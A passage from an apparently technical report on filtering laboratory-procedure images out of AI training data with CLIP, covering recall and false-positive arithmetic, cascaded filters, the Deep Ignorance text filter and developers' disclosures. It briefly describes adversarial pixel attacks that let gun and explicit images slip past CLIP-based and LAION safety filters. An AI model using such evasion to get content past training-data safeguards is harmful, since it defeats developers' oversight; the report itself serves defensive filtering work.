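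This is not proof, because a language model can misunderstand the question or lack the chemical knowledge to answer it, even if its image encoder has captured the relevant detail. On real sexual images in UnsafeBench, the CLIP-based safety checker beat two of the three multimodal language models. CLIP could similarly do better on a simple visual target than BEAKER suggests.

A filter also has an easier task in some respects. It doesn't have to determine whether a precipitate has formed or which valve to turn. It may only need to rank pictures of pipetting above pictures of cooking, which BEAKER doesn't test because it has no pictures of cooking. BEAKER's results are more relevant to a filter that must distinguish one bench technique from similar ones. Specific prompts usually work better than a broad one, as noted earlier, but they only help here if CLIP can recognise what they describe.

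A developer could test how well CLIP similarity picks out laboratory images by scoring a few thousand frames from FineBio and PhysLab against prompts for the steps they show, with cooking and workshop pictures as negatives. This would take little work because the frames are already labelled. The images in each dataset come from very few rooms, so the developer would also need to check the result on web photographs.

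### Laboratory safety monitoring

Safety monitoring is similar to filtering, because a model has to decide whether a laboratory picture warrants an alarm without being told where to look. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests seven multimodal language models on this task. The images are synthetic, because real accidents are too dangerous to stage. A language model turned written scenarios into lists of objects, their states and the relations between them, and an image generator then drew each scene. The dataset has 1,207 images, of which 37% show a hazard, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

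The models judged either the picture or the written list. The table gives F1 scores for a list without labels that name a risk.

| Model | Picture only | Written list only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 |

All the models could judge laboratory safety from a written scene, but most were much less accurate when they had to find the same facts in a picture. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the least, but it had an advantage because Chakraborty and colleagues had used it to decide which generated images were good enough to keep. Asking a model to list the objects and relations before judging the scene raised Claude's score from 0.62 to 0.70 but barely changed Gemini's. A developer who sends doubtful images to a multimodal language model could try the same instruction.

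Chakraborty and colleagues first considered another model, GPT-5.2-Pro, for checking the images. It counted a scene as hazardous because it contained a biological waste container, although the hazard would be storing the waste improperly. CLIP is at least as likely to make this mistake, because a prompt score mostly reflects which objects are in the picture.

Three small models each found only one of the 13 hazards in a set of 21 real photographs. After training on the synthetic images, they found between four and seven. They raised no false alarms on the eight safe photographs before or after this training. The set is tiny, but the results suggest that synthetic images can supply some of the labelled examples that a trained detector needs.

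*LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much specialised training can help. It tested whether models could spot failed runs by simulated laboratory robots. General-purpose models were right 47% to 60% of the time, while a model trained on such runs reached 90.8% in the simulated environments it had trained on.

### Small objects and the edges of the picture

Photographs of school laboratories often show the pupils in the middle and the apparatus small and to one side. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP models tend to miss things away from the centre. It tested them on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose between the object, the furniture, both (always the correct answer) and a wrong answer. Objects on the furniture were near the centre, and those under or beside it were usually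 further out.

| Model | Object near the centre | Object off-centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% |

All 17 models in the study did worse on off-centre objects, by between 17.5 and 56 points. Not all of this is due to position, since an object under a chair may also be partly hidden or look smaller. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures onto textured backgrounds and changed only their position. For pictures the size of one of the squares that the model processes, ViT-L/14 scored 30.5% at the centre and 26.0% near the edge, so position clearly matters, but its effect was much smaller in this controlled test. Accuracy was low even at the centre and rose as the pasted pictures got larger, so the small size of the apparatus is probably the bigger problem on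 a cluttered bench.

The cause seems to be how CLIP summarises the picture. Many CLIP models combine information from all the squares into one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the image embedding. The class token weights each square, and Chew and colleagues found that most of the weight went to the centre. The vectors for other squares still contained information about the off-centre objects, but much of it did not reach the embedding.

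They tried changing the weights without retraining the model. In the last layer, the class token also gives some weight to itself. If $a_0$ is that weight and $a_1,\ldots,a_N$ are the weights of the $N$ squares, the new weights are

$$\tilde a_0=0,\qquad \tilde a_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_k}$$

The class token now draws only on the squares, whose weights relative to each other stay the same. This raised accuracy on off-centre objects from 31.9% to 49.2% for ViT-B/32, but only from 76.7% to 77.3% for ViT-L/14. It changes the image embeddings, so a developer would have to decide whether to use it before embedding a collection. Drawing red boxes around objects that another model had detected helped some CLIP models and harmed others.

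The usual way of preparing images makes this worse, because the software shrinks the picture and then keeps only the central square. A 16:9 video frame loses about 22% of its width on each side. If the burette stands near the left edge, it is cropped out and no prompt can find it. A developer can avoid this by adding blank borders instead of cropping, which makes everything smaller, or by embedding overlapping squares from the left and right, which takes twice the computation. Closer crops, like those that improved bird classification, would centre and enlarge the hand or the tap.

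### Purpose

Suppose a school lesson and a research project with restricted access produce identical photographs of a gloved hand holding a pipette over a row of tubes. Their CLIP embeddings are identical, so they get the same score for every prompt, and any threshold flags both or neither. A trained detector or a multimodal language model that is given only the photographs has the same limitation.

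For the FineBio videos, for example, Yagi and colleagues had participants use distilled water in place of the reagents, for convenience and safety. The videos therefore show people performing the steps of DNA extraction without extracting any DNA. A viewer could not tell this from the clear liquid in the tubes.

Photographs from the two settings would rarely be identical in practice. A classroom may have posters on the wall and several pupils at each bench, and a filter could learn to use such clues. It would then be recognising the setting, so it would make mistakes whenever the setting was misleading or out of the frame. Suppose a collection has 1,000 close-ups of pipetting that look alike, and ten of them come from restricted research. To remove those ten by their appearance, a filter would also have to remove the other 990.

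Captions and the surrounding web page may give the purpose. But if a model wrote new captions for the collection, they may contain only information visible in the picture.

It is also unclear how much the purpose of the work shown in a photograph matters for training data. A model can learn how to hold a pipette equally well from a photograph of a lesson or one of research. To keep a technique out of a model, a developer has to filter out both. If the technique is too common and useful to remove, the developer has to leave both in and rely on other safeguards.

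## A laboratory-procedure filter worked through on five billion images

Suppose a developer wants to remove photographs of titrations from a collection of 5 billion web images, slightly smaller than LAION-5B. Assume that 1 image in 100,000 shows a titration, or 50,000 in total, and that the filter has a recall of 90%, so it flags 45,000 of them. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real share of titrations could be several times higher or lower. The number of harmless images the developer also loses depends on the filter's false-positive rate.

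| False-positive rate | Other images flagged | Precision | Harmless images lost per titration removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 200 million | 0.02% | 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 5 million | 0.9% | 110 |
| 0.0009% | 45,000 | 50% | 1 |

The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of the harmless images in Leu and colleagues' tests. A false-positive rate of 4% is therefore realistic for a prompt filter, and 0.1% would be about ten times better than the checker's best result. Even at 0.1%, fewer than one flagged image in 100 would show a titration.

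A filter with low precision can still be useful. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) reports that LAION removed 176 million images, about 3% of LAION-5B, when it used its NSFW detector to make a safe edition. A developer with 5 billion images might accept losing 200 million if they were a random selection.

The harmless images removed by mistake would not be a random selection, so the overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to how many of the pictures the developer most wants to keep would be lost. Suppose 1% of the collection, or 50 million images, are ordinary technical photographs of instruments, workshops and science lessons. A filter with an overall false-positive rate of 1% could remove all of them and no other harmless image. At 0.1%, it could still remove a tenth of them.

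The 5,000 titrations that the filter misses also matter. If the logarithmic trend that Udandarao and colleagues found also holds when images are removed, removing 99% of the titrations lowers the model's accuracy by twice as many points as removing 90%. Raising the filter's recall from 90% to 99% would then lower accuracy as much as raising it from zero to 90%. This is only a rough guide, because the study compared different concepts and did not gradually delete images of one concept.

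### How far apart the scores must be

A filter with one prompt and one threshold can reach these rates only if titrations score well above other images. Assume that the scores of both groups follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the averages are $\mu_t$ for titrations and $\mu_o$ for other images. With a threshold $\tau$, the recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$ are

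$$R=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t-\tau}{\sigma}\right),\qquad F=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_o-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. Inverting both equations and subtracting removes the threshold and leaves the gap between the averages, in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_o}{\sigma}=\Phi^{-1}(R)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

For 90% recall, $\Phi^{-1}(R)$ is 1.28. A false-positive rate of 4% adds 1.75 and a rate of 0.1% adds 3.09.

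| Recall | False-positive rate | Gap needed, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 4% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5.4 |

If the standard deviation is 0.02, as in the earlier invented examples, a gap of 3.0 standard deviations is 0.06 in cosine similarity, and a gap of 4.4 is almost 0.09. If other images average 0.15, titration images would have to average 0.21 for the smaller gap and about 0.24 for the larger.

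These gaps are large. With a gap of 3.0, a random titration image would outscore a random other image 98.4% of the time, and with a gap of 4.4, 99.9% of the time. LAION's watermark detector scored 74% on the same measure, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.9. Even a filter that does very well on this kind of ranking test can flag hundreds of millions of harmless images.

The assumption of two bell curves is also optimistic, because "other images" include both sofas and burettes, and their scores will not form a single bell curve. Suppose titrations average 4.4 standard deviations above images in general, but the 50 million technical photographs average 2 above. The developer sets the threshold at 3.09, expecting a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

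| Group | Images | Average score, in standard deviations | Share flagged | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titrations | 50,000 | 4.4 | 90% | 45,000 |
| Technical photographs | 50 million | 2.0 | 14% | 6.9 million |
| Everything else | 4.95 billion | 0 | 0.1% | 5 million |

Technical photographs make up 1% of the collection but more than half of the false positives. The overall false-positive rate is 0.24% instead of the expected 0.1%. More seriously, the filter removes one in seven technical photographs.

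### A test that would measure the gap

A developer could measure the real gap with a few thousand labelled photographs and a large unlabelled sample. The test needs three sets of images.

The targets should be about 400 photographs of titrations from many schools, websites and cameras. The developer should collect them without CLIP, for example by searching captions and teachers' web pages or by taking new photographs, because a CLIP search returns pictures CLIP already scores high. With 400 targets, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

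The hard negatives should be ordinary technical photographs, about 1,000 from each of several groups:

- instruments and glassware that nobody is using
- people in white coats or goggles who are posing, lecturing or walking past
- other bench work, such as filtering or rinsing a burette
- workshops, factories and repair benches
- look-alikes from elsewhere, such as bartenders, pharmacists and hospital drips

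Each group needs its own false-positive rate, since an average would depend on how many pictures of each kind the developer collected. Whether flagging a picture of a filtration is a mistake depends on the filter's purpose. A developer who wants to remove all bench work would count that group as targets.

The third set is a random sample of, say, 10 million images from the collection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 10,000 of them, including about 90 real titrations. The set needs hardly any labelling, because a person could look at a few hundred flagged images and correct the count. A small sample can't measure very low rates. If a filter flags nothing in 10,000 images, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which is 1.5 million images in the full collection.

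Recall for a rare target can't be measured in the same way, by looking through the images that the filter let pass. A filter with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate leaves 5,000 titrations among 4.8 billion images, or one in 960,000. A person who checked 10,000 of those images would almost certainly find no titrations, and the filter would appear to have perfect recall.

The developer should choose the prompts and the threshold on one half of the labelled images and calculate the results on the other half. Photographs from the same website or the same room should stay in the same half. The results should include the gap $d$ between the targets and each group of negatives, and the actual share of each group above the threshold, which doesn't depend on the scores following a bell curve.

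A small set of matched pairs would show whether CLIP recognises the procedure or only its surroundings. A photographer could take one picture of a student titrating and another of the same student rinsing the burette, at the same bench and from the same angle. If the titration picture scores higher in about half of 100 such pairs, the prompt does not distinguish the two steps, even if it separates laboratories from living rooms well.

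### A few labelled examples instead of a prompt

The same test can compare prompts with other ways of using the stored embeddings. A linear classifier replaces the text embedding with a vector $w$ fitted to labelled examples, so running it takes no more compute than running a prompt.

On average, prompts matched a classifier trained on four labelled examples per category. Radford and colleagues also estimated how many examples per category the classifier needed to match prompts on each dataset. The median was 5.4, the mean was 20.8, and ImageNet needed 16. They explain that prompts do well because a sentence specifies the concept directly, while a classifier has to infer it from examples. Four photographs of titrations may all show a white coat, a window and a blue liquid, and the photographs alone don't establish which of these matters.

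An obvious improvement is to start from the prompt and let the examples correct it. Radford and colleagues tried this by penalising classifiers that moved away from the text embedding $y$, which means minimising

$$\text{loss}(w)+\lambda\lVert w-y\rVert^2$$

The best penalty strength, $\lambda$, found in tuning was often so large that the classifier was practically identical to the prompt, so a handful of examples added little. Q16, which also started from sentences, needed 60 labelled images to exceed 90% accuracy, though on a different task.

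The benchmark comparison probably understates how much examples can improve a filter. In Radford and colleagues' tests, each category had the same small number of examples. A developer looking for titrations lacks only positive examples, because 100,000 random web images contain about one titration and can be used as negatives with almost no checking. One person could collect a few dozen positive photographs and a few thousand technical ones in a day or two, so a developer should try this before relying on prompts alone.

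### Similarity to example images

Another method skips the training and compares each image with a set of labelled pictures. Croce and colleagues tested this by filtering guns out of ImageNet. They collected 500 Flickr pictures of firearms and 500 of common things such as dogs, chairs and clocks. They then gave each ImageNet picture the label of the example whose image embedding had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

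The test set had about 4,000 images from ImageNet's three gun categories and 10,000 safe images. The last column of the table shows the result on 1,000 gun images after an attack that changed their pixels slightly to push each image's embedding towards those of safe images.

| Model | Gun images caught | Safe images kept | Gun images caught after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 99.1% | 83.6% | 9.9% |
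| DINO, trained without text | 99.0% | 79.9% | 20.5% |
| CLIP fine-tuned to resist such attacks | 98.0% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

CLIP missed fewer than one gun in 100, but it flagged 16.4% of the safe images. On 5 billion images, that would be 820 million false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, these two rates imply that the average scores for gun images and safe images are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. A stricter rule that caught only 90% of the guns would still flag about 2% of the safe images, twenty times the 0.1% in the calculation above.

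This was also an easy task. The safe images came from ten ImageNet categories: desktop computers, car wheels, frilled lizards, lorikeets, snow ploughs, otters, fire engines, koalas, tuskers and African hunting dogs. None of them looks much like a gun. The test had no lookalikes such as power drills, telescopes or toy pistols, which would be the equivalent of catalogue photos of burettes in a search for titrations. A gun is also a solid object with a distinctive outline, and it is usually the main subject of an ImageNet picture labelled with its name, whereas a titration is an action performed with transparent equipment.

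CLIP may have flagged so many safe images because the safe examples it compared them with were too narrow, though Croce and colleagues don't break the errors down by category. A snow plough or a car wheel has no close match among rabbits, wallets and clocks, so the nearest picture might well be a metal gun. If so, safe examples that covered more of the web would remove many of the false alarms. For a laboratory filter, they should include plenty of technical photographs.

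The results were better for sexual images, where the examples and the test images came from the same dataset. With 500 explicit and 500 neutral examples, CLIP caught 99.4% of the explicit test images and kept 95.4% of the safe ones. LAION's trained detector caught 99.6% and kept 98.2%. The simple CLIP comparison did well with less than a hundredth of the detector's training examples, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms.

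Comparing an image with 1,000 examples takes 1,000 dot products instead of one, which is still far less work than embedding the image. Mistakes are also easy to correct. If the filter keeps flagging pictures of dentists, the developer can add some of them to the safe examples without training anything.

Attacks are probably a minor concern for a laboratory filter, since most people who post pictures of titrations have no reason to disguise them. However, someone who wanted particular images in a training set could disguise them to pass the filter. Training a detector on top of CLIP doesn't solve this problem, since the same kind of attack reduced the share of explicit images that LAION's detector caught from 99.6% to 28.2%.

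### Which model to filter with

Newer CLIP models score higher on ImageNet, but Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a model's ImageNet score does not predict how well it works as a caption-match filter. They used different CLIP models to filter the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs, trained a new model on each filtered set and measured the new model's accuracy. One model that scored 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP was as good a filter.

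The quality of the filtering model's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained a series of models on 10 million pairs, starting with a carefully selected dataset and replacing more and more of it with raw web data. The models' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply after the first small addition of raw data. After that, the datasets they selected were only slightly better than unfiltered data.

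One possible reason is that many captions in raw web data don't match their pictures. A model trained on them may still recognise a dog, but it also learns to accept poor matches, which a caption-match filter is meant to reject. The best filter in the study was a small ViT-B/32 model trained on 357 million pairs with captions that people had checked, and larger models brought little benefit.

They also tried trained detectors, including a classifier on OpenAI's CLIP embeddings that learned to separate ImageNet pictures from random web images.

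| Filter | ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.6% |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings, ImageNet pictures as positives | 26.6% |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings, selected web pictures as positives | 21.8% |
| Caption-match filter with a CLIP model trained on the selected web pictures | 28.9% |

The caption-match filter did best, but that result doesn't count against a trained detector for titrations. The classifiers looked only at the image, while the goal was a set of pictures with good captions. A laboratory filter has a different goal, and the study didn't measure how well any model finds a particular subject. The study does give a reason to compare candidate models, including small and older ones, on laboratory pictures before embedding 5 billion images with the model that scores best on a general benchmark.

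### Passing candidates to a stronger model

CLIP could select candidates with little compute, and a slower, more accurate model could make the final decision, as Yue and colleagues did with diagrams. Suppose CLIP has 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, and the stronger model recognises 95% of the titrations that reach it.

| | Titrations | Other images | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
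| Whole collection | 50,000 | 5 billion | 0.001% |
| Flagged by CLIP | 45,000 | 200 million | 0.02% |
| Still flagged if the stronger model wrongly keeps 1% | 42,750 | 2 million | 2% |
| Still flagged if it wrongly keeps 0.1% | 42,750 | 200,000 | 18% |

If the stronger model has a 1% error rate, the developer loses 2 million harmless images instead of 200 million. Even if all of them were technical photographs, they would be 4% of the 50 million in the collection. Combined recall drops to 85.5%.

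Filtering with CLIP first also cuts the cost of checking by a factor of 25. At the $20 per 1,000 images that GPT-4V cost in UnsafeBench, checking all five billion images would cost $100 million, while checking only CLIP's candidates would cost $4 million. Current models may well be cheaper, but the ratio depends only on how many images CLIP passes on.

The stronger model never checks the titrations that CLIP misses, and they end up in the training set, so the developer would want high recall from CLIP. With a gap of 3.0 standard deviations, raising CLIP's recall from 90% to 99% means lowering the threshold until 24% of other images score above it, and the stronger model would then have to check 1.2 billion images. With a poor prompt, the developer therefore either misses titrations or pays a lot to run the stronger model.

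The error rates in the table are assumptions, and the real ones could be worse than a test on ordinary web images suggests. CLIP removes nearly all the sofas and football matches before the stronger model runs. The false-positive rate that matters is therefore the stronger model's rate on the images CLIP lets through, which are mostly of things like burettes, bars and school laboratories.

#### The text filter in *Deep Ignorance*

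*Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage text filter for removing documents with knowledge related to biological threats from 410 million web documents. The first stage used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers that experts had labelled. Any document with at least two of the terms went on to ModernBERT, a small language model trained to classify such documents. All others stayed in the training data without further checks.

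A simple word search using the blocklist cleared all but 8.4% of the web documents, and only those went to the classifier. As a result, building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the language model.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, which implies that it also flagged about 53% of the harmless ones. The harmless test documents were hard negatives, largely biology papers or lectures and exams rewritten from them. On the web, the blocklist flagged at most 8.4% of harmless documents. A laboratory filter would probably show the same kind of difference, flagging a larger share of harmless technical photographs than of random images.

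The team also found that classifiers trained only on scientific papers might not recognise the same knowledge elsewhere. To add variety, they had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also collected about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, had a larger language model label them, and added them to the training and test data. The developer of an image filter could copy this last step by running the CLIP prompts on part of the collection, labelling a few thousand of the flagged images and training the stronger model on them, so that it learns from the kind of mistake it will have to correct.

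The second stage made less difference to the final language models than you might expect from the numbers so far. The next table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The last column leaves out questions that other models could answer without seeing the question.

| Filter | All questions | Without guessable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
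| None | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist alone | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, plus the classifier in the last phase of training | 41.2% | 33.9% |

In that last phase, which used about a tenth of the training text, the classifier kept almost half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. Using the classifier throughout training generally led to slightly higher scores on both general knowledge and the target topics, though the filter was meant to keep the latter low. The blocklist alone lowered the average general score by less than one percentage point, so a developer who can spare 8% of the data hardly needs the second stage.

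It may matter more for images. The blocklist reached 98% recall because technical documents name their subject, often many times, whereas a photograph of a titration may contain no words. A prompt would need a gap of about 3.4 standard deviations to match that recall while flagging 8.4% of other images. A developer could also run a blocklist on the captions and send an image to the stronger model if either the blocklist or the prompt score flagged it. This would catch some titrations with low prompt scores but good captions, using almost no extra compute.

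In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding a prompted language model as a second stage did not help. The model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of the hazardous topics than one trained without any filter. One explanation they suggest is that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, on which the prompted model had narrowly beaten the fine-tuned classifier (an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94). The successful second stage in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on labelled documents, including real web pages. Two text experiments can't settle how to choose the stronger model for an image filter, but they are a reason to train it on real candidate images, or at least to test its prompt on them.

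### What developers say they filter

Published descriptions of training data from 2026 contain little about filtering images for weapons-related content. OpenAI says it used safety classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content" in the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and it gives sexual material as the example. Its biological-risk policy for images applies only when people use the product. OpenAI reports that the model that enforces the policy has recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems but gives no figures.

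The statements about video are broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than a million hours of video, including instructional material, "filtered for quality and safety". Laboratory procedures are likely to appear in instructional video, so it would be useful to know what the safety filter screens for. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* says Google filtered training videos for "compliance, safety, and quality metrics". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but does not specify in that passage what the classifiers were for.

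In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) assess an Amazon model that takes text, images and video. The report concentrates on safeguards after training and lists trained refusals, content filters and monitoring. The team also tested the model with pictures of 105 chemical structures to see whether it would answer safe questions and refuse dangerous ones. Amazon therefore treats images as a possible route to hazardous chemistry, but the report doesn't mention removing such images from the training data.

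None of these statements describes a developer removing training images because they showed weapons or laboratory work. The clearest statements about such filtering concern text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card for OpenAI's open-weight language model, in which the company says it filtered the training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge by reusing its earlier CBRN filters.

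A developer could filter images without saying so. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies have the resources for this kind of work but avoid revealing how they prepare their training data because of competition and copyright concerns. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.
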